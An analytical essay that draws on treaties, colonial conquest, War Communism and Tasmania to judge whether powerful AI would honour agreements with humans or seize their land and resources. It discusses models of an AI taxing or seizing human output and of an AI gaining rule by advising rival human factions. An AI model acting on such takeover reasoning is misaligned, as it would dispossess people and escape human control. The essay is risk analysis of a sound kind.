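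Tlaxcala was also unusually fortunate among Spain's allies. The neighboring city of Huejotzingo had fought for Cortés too. In 1560 its council wrote to King Philip II that the city had served Spain faithfully and that heavy tribute was now ruining it. Tlaxcala had been a larger and more important ally, and it sent delegations to Spain to argue its case. The Crown also had reason to listen, because it did not want the conquistadors to become independent lords. Tlaxcala's case alone therefore makes Spain look more faithful to its allies than it was.

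### Three ways an agreement can fail

People often confuse three outcomes when they argue over whether strong powers keep their treaties. One is open breach, in which the stronger side violates a term still in force. Georgia did this when it gave away Cherokee land, and the federal government did too when it let Georgia proceed despite having guaranteed that land to the Cherokee in 1791.

Another is forced renegotiation or reinterpretation, in which the stronger side obtains a new text, or a new reading of the old one, that permits what it wants. New Echota was a forced renegotiation. The Lakotas' treaty of 1868 required three-quarters of the adult men to approve any further sale of reservation land. After gold was found in the Black Hills, American commissioners collected signatures from about a tenth of the men, and in 1877 Congress treated that as a sale. An 1861 treaty went further. The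 Arapahos and Cheyennes agreed that the president, with the assent of Congress, could change any of their earlier treaties, so that the United States could alter its promises without breaking them or negotiating again.

Reinterpretation can also favor the weaker side. American judges read unclear passages in Indian treaties as the tribes would have understood them. *Indian Canon Originalism* traces this rule to an 1832 Supreme Court decision, but the tribes benefited from it mostly long after they had lost the land.

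In the remaining outcome, the stronger side keeps to the letter of the agreement, but the weaker side still declines. In the Treaty of Canandaigua of 1794, the United States promised the Iroquois nations $4,500 worth of goods every year. It still sends them $4,500 worth of cloth. That was a substantial payment at the time, but now it buys each person only a small piece of fabric. A fixed payment to humans in an economy run by AI could shrink in the same way. If it began as 10 percent of the economy and the economy doubled every five years, it would be less than 0.2 percent after thirty years, even if the AI never missed a payment. A stronger side that keeps one clause may also still break others. In the 1960s the United States built a dam that flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land that the same treaty had guaranteed.

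The alliance studies detect only open breach. Spirling's scale can detect renegotiation, but neither method would show anything wrong with the cloth. So a prediction that AI systems will keep their agreements might be right even if humans end up with very little.

### The mechanisms behind these failures

Each new negotiation lets the stronger side reset the terms to match the current balance of power. The United States got most of the Cherokees' original territory by returning every few years to ask for more, which it could do without breaking its early treaties. An agreement with AI that needed regular renewal would have the same weakness. A permanent settlement would give the stronger side fewer chances to reset the terms, but a badly drafted one would also be harder for humans to correct.

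A strong party can also choose whom to deal with. To guard against this, the Cherokees made it a capital crime to sell land without the nation's authority. The US Senate still ratified the Treaty of New Echota, whose signers lacked that authority, and in 1839 other Cherokees killed three of the leading signers. If an AI needed human consent to something, it could look for the government or company most willing to agree. A rule about who may sign for humanity would help only if the AI had some reason to respect it.

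The people who sign an agreement may not control everyone on their own side. Assadi himself attributes Cherokee removal partly to the government's inability to police its settlers, and attempts to evict settlers had already failed in the 1780s. An AI system might sincerely intend to leave human property alone but be unable to stop other AI systems from taking it.

The people who gain from breaking an agreement can also be different from those who bear the burden. Georgia's settlers got the land, while much of the burden fell on federal taxpayers and soldiers. This is a problem for any argument that AIs would respect property because robbing humans would harm AIs as a whole. If many AIs have separate aims, one might keep what it takes while all of them become less trusted. A single dominant AI with no serious rival would bear the whole loss of trust itself, but it would also need the trust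 of fewer others.

A bad reputation restrains a strong party only if the people who think badly of it can act on that opinion. The tribes of the Ohio country could fight in 1790, and the Tlaxcalans could refuse to go north in 1591. Spain offered the Tlaxcalans new privileges that year because it still needed their help.

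## Whether the stronger side still gains from the weaker

In 1591 Spain needed the Tlaxcalans because few other people would settle its northern frontier. In the 1830s Georgia's settlers wanted nothing from the Cherokees except their land. The Tlaxcalans were useful, meaning that the stronger side would have lost something if they had stopped producing. People can be useless in this sense and still occupy something valuable. A landlord who takes a share of his tenant's crop loses income if the tenant leaves, but the same landlord gains if he would rather build houses on the field.

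Humans could do useful work for far more capable AI, but they also occupy land and use energy and metals that it could put to other purposes. Anyone who argues that AI would spare humans because they are productive has to show that their work is worth more to it than the resources they take up.

### Furs, land and labor

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why relations between Native Americans and settlers grew more violent if both sides would rather settle a dispute than fight over it. They argued that the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating, as The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains. Suppose some settlers value a valley at 100 and are certain to win a war for it, but the war would cost them 40. They will pay up to 40 to get the valley peacefully, including the cost of bargaining. If better rifles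 cut the cost of war to 15, they will pay no more than 15. If the federal army then does most of the fighting at other taxpayers' expense, war might cost the settlers only 5. Bargaining with several bands that each claim the valley could cost more than that, in which case the settlers would prefer to fight. The standing army is an important part of Anderson and McChesney's explanation because settlers who fought in their own militia bore more of the cost themselves.

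The record broadly fits. From the founding of the United States until about 1830, treaties were frequent and battles were rare, according to *Raid or Trade?*, a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics. Warfare became the main way to settle disputes as the frontier moved west. *The elasticity of force*, a thesis from Montana State University, describes the same change from buying land to taking it. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) emphasizes that relations were often coercive even without open war, so the lack of battles does not show that the tribes consented freely. The Cherokees, for example, lost their eastern land without fighting a war for it.

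The settlers' calculation did not depend on what the tribe produced, so the tribe could raise the price of its land by fighting harder but not by farming better. In the fur trade, by contrast, European merchants relied on Native hunters for furs, so a war with the hunters meant losing furs as well as soldiers. Selling land did not protect the seller in this way, because the buyer had no use for him afterward.

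In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, the historian Patrick Wolfe (2006) bases a theory of colonialism on a similar distinction, between colonies that lived off native labor and settler colonies, where the colonists wanted the land itself. Settlers broke up the native society and built a new one in its place. Wolfe calls this a logic of elimination but distinguishes it from genocide, since a society can also disappear through removal or assimilation.

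He illustrates the distinction with how Americans classified people by race. The children of enslaved Africans added to their owners' wealth, and the rules came to count anyone with a known African ancestor as Black. More Native Americans meant more people with a claim to land, and official rules often required a minimum share of Native ancestry, so intermarriage reduced the number of people counted as Native.

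Colonists did not always know at the start which sort of colony they were founding. Wolfe (2013) writes that they generally began by trying to persuade the natives to work for them. He treats mining in the Andes and cattle ranching in Australia as exceptions to what usually followed. In the Andes, being useful to the colonists did not mean being treated well. The Spanish Crown had a reason to keep highland communities in existence but very little reason to make them comfortable, and it forced them to send about a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí, where many died.

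The Mongol court debated the same choice in north China around 1230. According to Chinese accounts, an official told Ögedei, Genghis Khan's son and successor, that the conquered Chinese were of no use and that the Mongols should clear the land for pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser who had served the previous dynasty, replied that taxing the same people could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 bolts of silk and more than 400,000 sacks of grain a year. Ögedei let him try, and promoted him when the revenue arrived. The story comes from Yelü Chucai's admirers, who may have embellished it. His argument only had to show that the farmers were worth more to the Mongols than pasture, whether or not the Mongols cared about them. About ten years later, the court handed tax collection to a merchant who promised to double the revenue.

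In Mexico, the Spaniards needed people who could collect tribute and knew who owed it, so they left many Aztec and other native nobles in charge of their towns. Cortés granted the tribute of the town of Tacuba to a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma. Over the following century, epidemics killed most of the tribute payers, Spanish officials took over more of the nobles' work, and most noble families lost their wealth and authority. The Mongols and the conquistadors both lived largely on what the conquered people produced, so the restraint Assadi credits them with is weak evidence of how a conqueror would behave if it could produce everything itself.

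### Russia under War Communism

Assadi's main evidence that mass seizure ruins an economy is War Communism, the policy of Russia's Bolshevik government from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, took grain from the peasants and banned private trade. They also hoped to abolish money. Trotsky recalled Lenin predicting that socialism would prevail within half a year and make Russia the greatest state in the world. In 1921, large-scale industry produced about a fifth of what it had in 1913, and agriculture about three-fifths, according to Alec Nove's standard history of the Soviet economy.

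Assadi presents the collapse as the result of abolishing property and mentions the world war and the civil war mainly as background, but the wars deserve more weight. Output was already falling before the Bolsheviks took power. The civil war then cut factories off from the coal of the Donets basin and the oil of Baku, foreign governments blockaded the ports, and workers left the cities to find food or join an army. Steel mills without coal would have stopped no matter who owned them. We can't use the recovery after 1921 to separate the causes either, because the government abandoned War Communism just as the fighting was ending. We therefore can't attribute the whole four-fifths fall in industrial output to confiscation.

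Grain provides clearer evidence. Requisition squads were supposed to take whatever a household had beyond its own needs, so a family that planted an extra field could expect to lose the crop. Many peasants planted less and hid what they had. In March 1921 the government replaced requisitioning with a fixed tax and let the peasants sell the rest. It set the tax at 240 million poods of grain a year (a pood is about 16 kilograms), down from a requisition target of 423 million. The harvest had fallen from about 80 million tons in 1913 to under 40 million in the drought year of 1921, and by 1925 it was back above 70 million. Peace and better weather explain part of the recovery. Still, the government detested private trade and had the army to suppress it, yet decided it would do better by taking less.

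But it needed the peasants because it had no other way to feed the cities. A government with machines that could plant and harvest without them would have had much less reason to change its policy. Assadi's other reason for AIs to hold back, fear of being the next victim, depends on other AIs, not on what humans produce.

### From sanctions to taxes

Lenin's change of policy is an example of the choice Thompson models. Thompson imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with no regard for human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own. He then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

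At first humans can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its computing power. The AI would gain most from unpunished theft, less from buying the zinc, and least from punished theft, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment and steals it otherwise. Humans will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson accepts that humans would let some small thefts pass, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI that understood this could take a great deal through many thefts, each too small to be worth punishing.

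Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Humans can move part of their production into a rival's territory. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good, so it may prefer to take part of their output each year. The threat of leaving works only if the rival would take less from them than the local AI would. Thompson suggests the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. The threat protects people who can move their livelihoods better than people whose wealth is a mine or a farm, such as the Cherokees, who moved west but couldn't take their fields with them.

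A single dominant AI would leave humans nowhere to go. Thompson argues that it would still hold back, for a reason he takes from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who expects to collect from the same people for many years has a stake in their prosperity, which Olson called an encompassing interest. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, and s what it can take in each later period from people who no longer have much reason to produce. Let T be what it could instead collect in taxes every period, with S larger than T and T larger than s. If δ is its discount factor, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

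T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side of the condition is the discounted value of the output the AI destroys by seizing, and the right side is what it gains at once by seizing instead of taxing. With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the condition is 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes if δ is at least about 0.67. If δ is 0.8, taxing is worth 4 / 0.2 = 20 and seizing is worth 10 + 0.8 / 0.2 = 14. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and seizing is worth 11. The same condition applies to the choice between skimming and stealing when there are rivals.

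Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and people can back it up. But an AI may also be able to use seized resources to produce more, which would give it a reason to seize them sooner. If seized resources would grow by 50 percent a period, a unit of zinc next period is worth only 1 / 1.5 of a unit now, which is the same 0.67. If they would grow faster than that, the AI in this example would seize everything even if it expected to live forever.

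In both of these repeated versions, the AI taxes or skims and never trades, because Thompson assumes that taking some of the zinc without payment always gives it more than buying zinc does. This is discouraging for humans who want to know whether AI would keep its agreements, since the AI leaves them part of their output without any agreement to do so. Thompson says that enslavement fits the same logic, with the AI providing food, health care and education to its slaves as long as this raises what it can extract from them. He adds that the AI might limit its own takings, perhaps by fixing a tax schedule, so that humans would dare to produce more. It would face the same problem as the restaurant owner with the greenhouse, because nobody could make it respect the limit once humans had invested.

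### Payment in advance

In the last version, the AI also has no long-term stake. It has one chance to take what it can, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. Thompson borrows his solution from Peter Leeson, an economist who studied trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Producers there kept little worth stealing and supplied goods to traders who had paid in advance. Humans could likewise produce only enough to live on until the AI paid them to produce more.

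The AI then compares buying with ignoring humans and spending its effort elsewhere. If the zinc is worth 8 to it on delivery and ignoring humans is worth 6, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor for the wait is at least 6 / 8, or 0.75. When the AI is patient enough, the humans receive their highest payoff, which is better than being taxed, even though Thompson presents this as the bleakest of his cases. They do better here because he lets them withhold their work, while he gives them no choices under the single dominant AI. If they could strike there too, they might do better than his result suggests.

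The strategy fails if the AI wants something that already exists, such as land, which villagers can't withhold by leaving their fields unplanted. Thompson assumes that the AI gains less from robbing people who live at subsistence than from ignoring them. If it wanted their land for solar panels, being poor would not protect them.

### If the AI can use the resources itself

Thompson's later takings, s, come from demoralized humans who have lost what they had. Suppose instead that after seizing the mines and land, the AI works them with its own machines and gets u in every later period. The case is an extension of Thompson's model and does not appear in his paper. Replacing s with u changes the condition for taxing to

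δ(S − u) ≥ S − T

If u is 5, the condition becomes 5δ ≥ 6, so δ would have to be at least 1.2. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so the AI does better by seizing, however patient it is. The same holds whenever u is at least as large as T, because seizing then gives the AI more at the start and no less afterward.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing at 4 a period | Value of seizing if later periods yield 1 | Value of seizing if later periods yield 5 |
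|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 505 |

If direct use yields 3, which is less than the tax, the AI will still tax humans, but only if δ is at least 6/7 (about 0.86). So the AI can threaten humans before it becomes as productive as the humans it would replace.

The losses from a war can make seizing humans' resources worse for the AI than taxing humans, but they are less likely to deter a patient AI. Suppose the AI loses 20 at the start by seizing the resources and gains 5 in each later period by using them directly. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing is worth 10 − 20 + 45 = 35 and taxing is worth 40, so the AI leaves humans in place. At 0.99, seizing is worth 485 and taxing 400, so the AI seizes the resources because it gives more weight to later gains. Patience therefore endangers people if their work is worth less to the AI than the resources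 they occupy, and Thompson's expectation that AI will be patient is good news only if their work remains worth more.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect of its projects, as a factory pollutes a river. He also thinks humans might pay it to stop. But they would need to have something the AI wanted, and an AI too strong to punish could take it.

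### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Thompson expects AI to value human output because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending its resources on that task, even if others are better at it.

Suppose the AI can use an hour on its chips either to produce engineering designs worth $100 to it or to check ten machines for faults. Each check then means giving up $10 worth of designs. A person needs an hour to check one machine. The AI is ten times faster at checking, but it still gains by hiring the person at any wage below $10 an hour.

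The person also has to live on that wage. The worker's upkeep is what the AI could have produced with the food, land and energy that support him for an hour. If upkeep is 3, the work yields a surplus of 7 for the two to divide. If upkeep is 12, supporting the worker takes more resources than his work is worth. The two could still trade if the worker owned the land that fed him, but an AI able to take the land would do better without him. Comparative advantage shows that trading beats having nothing to do with each other, but not that it beats replacing the other party.

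Technical progress can raise or lower the wage. If the AI's designs become ten times as valuable, the AI will pay up to 100 for each check. If it instead learns to check a thousand machines in an hour, it will pay no more than 0.1. Meanwhile, upkeep will probably rise as the AI finds better uses for land and energy.

Horses kept a comparative advantage, but it did not keep up their numbers. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could pull a cart as well as ever, but for most jobs its work no longer paid for its feed and stable. Horses had no property and no vote, so their case is harsher than that of humans who begin by owning everything.

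Thompson ends with Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher and the baker, not their benevolence, and says the same is true of alien intelligences. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on AI and markets, warns against this sort of extrapolation. Since the industrial revolution, factory owners in market economies have needed workers, and machines have multiplied what each worker can produce. If AI can supply both the labor and the machines, the mutual need that made self-interest so productive may disappear.

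### Many small bargains

Salib and Goldstein try to base peace on usefulness. They think that under present law, humans and AIs with different goals would be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace than at war. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A general peace treaty would not help, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it.

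But courts can enforce ordinary contracts. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations already can, a human might sell an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine design. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking on the first day. And once each side expects the other to keep trading, neither wants to end it.

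Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if δ, the discount factor per exchange, is very high. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a total value of 3 / (1 − δ). If δ is 0.999, the total is 3,000, so no number of exchanges can match the 5,000 from an attack. To match it, δ would have to be at least 0.9994. Their argument is stronger if many exchanges happen at once, and they expect billions of contracts. If δ is 0.95 a year, yearly trade worth 250 to the AI would match the gain from an attack.

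Even then, trade doesn't remove all the danger. If one side expects an attack, its best reply is still to attack, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein see this as a further reason for legal rights, which would signal that humans intend to trade. They think rights that only protect AIs, such as a right not to be shut down, would be less believable, because humans would lose by honoring them and might later revoke them.

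One of the historical studies they cite gives their view some support. The economist Saumitra Jha found in 2013 that Indian towns that were medieval trading ports were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than otherwise similar towns. Muslim merchants had overseas connections that their Hindu neighbors could neither copy nor seize, so both groups had reason to keep the peace. The effect lasted long after Europeans broke Muslim dominance of the ocean trade, which suggests that habits and institutions can outlast the mutual benefit that produced them. But the gap in capability between the two groups was never as large as the one that might develop between AI and humans.

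The proposal assumes that AIs will want something humans can supply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the resources humans own would support trade only until the AIs had bought them, so for trade to last, AIs must want human labor. They think AIs could still want it even after becoming better at every task, provided that the resource AIs are short of is one humans don't need. If AIs are short of chips, they may pay people to look after their machines to save computing time. If AIs are short of energy, they compete with people for it and have an incentive to take the power plants and let humans starve.

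Salib and Goldstein suggest that a capable AI could escape the energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make chips the scarce resource again. That might be true for a while, but an AI can also use energy, land and metals to make more chips, so a shortage of chips may eventually become a shortage of those resources, which humans also need.

### Lawful displacement

Owners can also lose their position without anyone breaking the law. Some people expect humans to live as wealthy investors while AIs do the work. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares such investors to the landed aristocracy on the eve of the industrial revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the productive land, controlled politics and lived on rent. The new factories, canals and railways needed a great deal of capital, so aristocrats should have been in an ideal position.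 Yet within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully.

Beren thinks landowners lost their position mainly because wealth took new forms. Industry grew faster than farming, and much of the growth went to new firms that started small and reinvested their profits. A landowner could not buy a share of everything, since many of the best firms did not need his money or were not for sale. He also could not tell how much a factory on his land would earn, so he could not set a rent that captured the whole gain. Even investors who pick the right firm depend on managers who know far more about it than they do. Beren expects all of this to be worse when the managers are AIs that think faster than their shareholders and deal with one another.

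British history supports much of this account. Cheap grain from the American prairies helped to halve the price of wheat in Britain between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell with it. Nobody confiscated the estates, although heavier inheritance taxes later pushed many families to sell. But some landowners did very well because of where their land was. The Grosvenor family, whose head is the Duke of Westminster, owned fields that became some of the most expensive districts of London, and it is still among the richest families in Britain. The aristocracy also lost power because other people gained the vote and used it, so economic change was not the only cause of its decline.

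*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to predictions of economic disempowerment on the grounds that some humans, though probably only a small fraction, will by default still own capital that earns a large income even if human labor becomes worthless. Beren mostly agrees about the income. He expects humans to lose control, but he thinks they could live far better than they do now even as their share of the economy shrinks toward zero, much as a minor aristocrat today has better medicine than a duke had in 1700.

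A shrinking share could also lower humans' standard of living if they have to bid against AIs for things that remain scarce. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and human wealth grows by only 50 percent during each doubling. Humans end up about 58 times richer, but the economy is 1,024 times larger, so if they owned all of it at the start, they now own less than 6 percent. They can buy 58 times as many manufactured goods if the prices of those goods stay the same, but less than 6 percent as much land as before if land prices rise as fast as the economy grows.

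## How large the capability gap is

The capability gap is the difference in what two parties can do, and it can have three sources. The first is tools, as when one side has steel and the other has stone. The second is organization, meaning how many people can act together and how well, with the help of things like armies, writing, banks and courts. The third is thinking ability, meaning what each side can learn and work out even with the best teachers and equipment.

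Human groups have often differed in tools and organization, but hardly any of their recorded dealings involved a gap in thinking ability. A child from any group who grows up in another learns its language and trades. The Neanderthals may be an exception, but nobody knows whether they thought less well than the modern humans who replaced them about 40,000 years ago, and no trace of any agreement between the two survives.

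When two sides have similar minds, the weaker side can copy the stronger side's tools and methods. The Mapuche of southern Chile had never seen a horse when the Spaniards arrived. Lautaro, a young Mapuche captive, learned how the Spanish cavalry fought while serving the governor, Pedro de Valdivia. He escaped, and in 1553 he led an army that killed Valdivia. According to Spanish chronicles, Lautaro sent in fresh squadrons one after another until the Spanish horses tired. Within a few decades the Mapuche had large cavalry forces of their own. After 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of their towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 Spain recognized the river as the border by treaty. The Mapuche kept most of their independence until the Chilean army, by then using modern rifles and the telegraph, conquered them between 1861 and 1883.

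### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that even a small gap can be enough for conquest. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital alone had more than 200,000 people. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually had about a thousand men. All three knew little about the places they attacked and had to deal with enemies among their own countrymen.

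Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain these victories. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He also rules out luck and individual genius, because three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a generation would be too great a coincidence. He concludes that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more practice. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. An AI with a similar advantage might therefore win without any new weapons. It could advise one group of humans against the others and end up as the real ruler.

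Several readers objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and it probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, which set off a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo replied that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. He also argued that if an invader starts with a ten-thousandth of its enemy's strength on paper, and disease kills 90 percent of the enemy, the invader still has only a thousandth of the enemy's strength, assuming strength falls in proportion to deaths. Its victory is then almost as surprising as before. His critics thought that a society loses far more than 90 percent of its strength when so many people die, because nobody is left to give orders or bring in the harvest. If it loses 99.9 percent, the invader has a tenth of its strength, and the victory is much less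 surprising.

The order of events in Mexico doesn't settle this. Before smallpox reached the capital in autumn 1520, Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and allied with Tlaxcala. But the Aztecs had also driven him out of the city with heavy losses, and he took it only after the epidemic.

Cortés's local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. By Kokotajlo's figures, the army that besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of it. Historians such as Matthew Restall describe the war as largely one between native powers. Kokotajlo attributes the alliances to Spanish diplomacy and asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against one another. But in 1521 Tlaxcala's leaders could reasonably have thought that they had used a few foreigners to destroy their oldest enemy, and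 if they misjudged anything, it was what would happen afterward.

Kokotajlo also says that the Spaniards' technology was only a little better, since both sides were feudal societies. This is doubtful for Mexico and Peru, whose people had no iron, horses, guns or oceangoing ships. It is much more plausible for Afonso, whose enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. But Afonso took ports, most of them within reach of his ships' guns, and left the large inland empires alone. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan. So none of the three cases shows a small force with only slightly better technology conquering an empire.

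The conquistadors also succeeded less regularly than Kokotajlo suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Four survivors reached Spanish territory eight years later. Florida had no emperor to take hostage and no network of resentful subject cities, so Narváez could not take over an existing system of rule as Cortés did.

The conquistadors show that a party can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, if its opponents are divided and some will fight on its side. Humans are divided, and many would accept an AI's help against a rival. But we can learn little from these conquests about how often such a party wins, or what it would do with allies it no longer needed.

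### Tasmania

Tasmania is at the other end of the range. Assadi calls it the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything clearly benefited the side that did it. In his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost almost all its technology, until it resembled a human group from half a million years ago. The British could not negotiate because no Tasmanian had the authority to negotiate. They killed most of the Tasmanians in a short war and sent the rest to a penal settlement, where they died out.

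Historians and archaeologists would agree with parts of this. When the British settled in 1803, the Tasmanians had a much smaller set of tools than the peoples of the mainland. In the 1970s the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that they had stopped making bone tools and eating scaled fish several thousand years earlier. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people improve on it by luck or insight, and a larger population has more of these people. Let α be the amount of skill an average copy loses and β the amount by which copies vary. The average skill then changes in each generation by

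−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who can learn from one another and ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 4,000, the bracket comes to about 8.9, so the group gradually loses any skill whose α is more than 8.9 times its β. With N = 100,000, the limit is about 12.1. Skills that fall between the two limits survive on a continent and disappear on an isolated island, even if the people in both places are equally intelligent.

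Other researchers dispute how much the Tasmanians lost. Some of the tools they lacked may have come into use on the mainland only after the seas rose, and people with plenty of seals and shellfish may have had little reason to fish. The claim that they could not make fire rests on a few colonial reports. Assadi notes that it is disputed, and the historian Rebe Taylor, after going back through the records, argued in 2008 that they could make fire. Even if they could not, Assadi's comparison with half a million years ago is wrong, because modern humans did not yet exist then. The Tasmanians' ancestors were modern humans who had reached the area about 40,000 years ago.

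Aboriginal Tasmanians also quickly adopted what the British brought. Tasmania had no dogs before the British came, but within a few years many bands were hunting with them. Tarenorerer, a woman who had lived among seal hunters, taught her followers to use muskets. So Tasmania is an extreme case of a gap in tools and organization, but it isn't evidence of a gap in thinking ability.

The colonists and the Tasmanians were also able to negotiate. The fighting was worst between about 1824 and 1831, as settlers built up the island's flocks to about a million sheep. It killed more than 200 colonists and probably 600 to 900 Tasmanians. In 1830 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur sent some 2,200 men across the settled districts in a line to drive the Tasmanians into a peninsula. The operation cost roughly half the colony's yearly budget and captured two people. Arthur had also sent George Augustus Robinson,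 a builder and lay preacher, to talk to the bands in the bush. In August 1831, according to his own journal, Robinson told Mannalargenna, a leader from the northeast, that if the attacks stopped, his people could stay in their own districts, with food, clothing and someone to protect them. At the end of that year, 26 survivors of the two nations that had fought hardest agreed to come in from the bush. They met Arthur in Hobart, and within two weeks they were on a ship to Flinders Island, north of Tasmania. Mannalargenna died there in 1835.

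Nobody wrote these promises down as a treaty, and historians disagree about what each side thought it had agreed to. But in 1846 eight Tasmanians petitioned Queen Victoria from Flinders Island, writing that they had not been taken prisoner, but had given up their country under an agreement with Robinson and Arthur and had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds treats the petition as strong evidence of a bargain. Arthur told London that it had been a serious mistake not to make a treaty when the colony began.

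When the government closed the Flinders Island settlement in 1847, fewer than 50 of the roughly 200 people sent there were still alive. Most of the others had died of disease. Some Tasmanians lived elsewhere, including women whom seal hunters had taken, often by force, to the islands of Bass Strait. Assadi told Filan that one small population descends from these women, that the Tasmanians are otherwise basically extinct, and that genetic evidence does not support many other people's claims to be Tasmanian. But well-documented families also descend from women such as Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island and recorded songs in her language on wax cylinders around 1900. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania, more than 5 percent of the population, identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Aboriginal Tasmanians disagree over who belongs, and governments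 generally go by ancestry, self-identification and community acceptance rather than genetic tests. Since 1995 the state has returned several pieces of land to Aboriginal Tasmanians, including the site of the Flinders Island settlement. The original languages have no native speakers left, but the community has built a new one, palawa kani, from old word lists and recordings.

Assadi thinks that the stronger side tends to take more when the difference in sophistication is larger. A comparison with the mainland suggests that two other factors mattered more in Tasmania: settlers wanted the grassland, and they had other people to look after the sheep. Both were also true in what is now Victoria, where the Aboriginal peoples had spear-throwers, shields and a much wider range of tools than Aboriginal Tasmanians. Their population still fell by about four-fifths in less than twenty years after settlers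 brought sheep there in 1835. The gap made the land easy to take, but once it was large enough for the settlers to win, a larger gap seems to have changed the outcome very little.

### Ants, honeyguides and horses

People turn to animals for examples of a clear gap in thinking ability. A common argument against expecting powerful AI to trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks humans don't trade with ants because they have no way to offer them a bargain, even though ants could do useful things. Ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops or leave our kitchens, and humans couldn't get most of this from them by force. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5. Ants may also lack the concepts or memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier.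 AI will be able to talk to humans, so she concludes that the ant case differs in an important way.

The partnership between people and the greater honeyguide, an African bird, is rough evidence that a little communication can support something close to trade, even across a very wide gap in thinking ability. The bird leads people to wild bees' nests. People open the nest with smoke and axes and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Yao honey hunters in Mozambique attract the bird with a special call. In 2016, Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues found that this call raised the chance of finding a nest from about 17 to 54 percent, compared with other sounds. Grace makes the same point about trade with ants, since an offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you" needs few concepts.

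The honeyguide can't enforce the bargain, though, so the humans decide what it gets. Yao hunters usually leave wax out for it. Hadza hunters in Tanzania often burn or bury the wax because they think a hungry bird will keep guiding, according to a 2014 study by Brian Wood and colleagues. The bird still guides people in both places.

Horses are a harder case for Grace. People communicate with them well enough to direct difficult work, but don't make contracts with them. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains why with a variation on the economist David Ricardo's example, in which England and Portugal both gain by trading cloth for wine. Suppose England's dictator conquers Portugal instead. He will still have each country make what it is relatively good at, but how well the Portuguese live now depends on what he wants. In Ricardo's version they could refuse to trade and make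 their own cloth, whereas under the dictator the alternative to obeying is death. Communication makes it possible to give orders as well as to trade.

Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while AI may eventually do everything humans can. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. She replies that even an unskilled creature can add value by moving out of the way, so that nobody has to kill it. That might keep people alive, but if moving is all they can offer, they would have to give up their land.

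### The mice and the ice-cream seller

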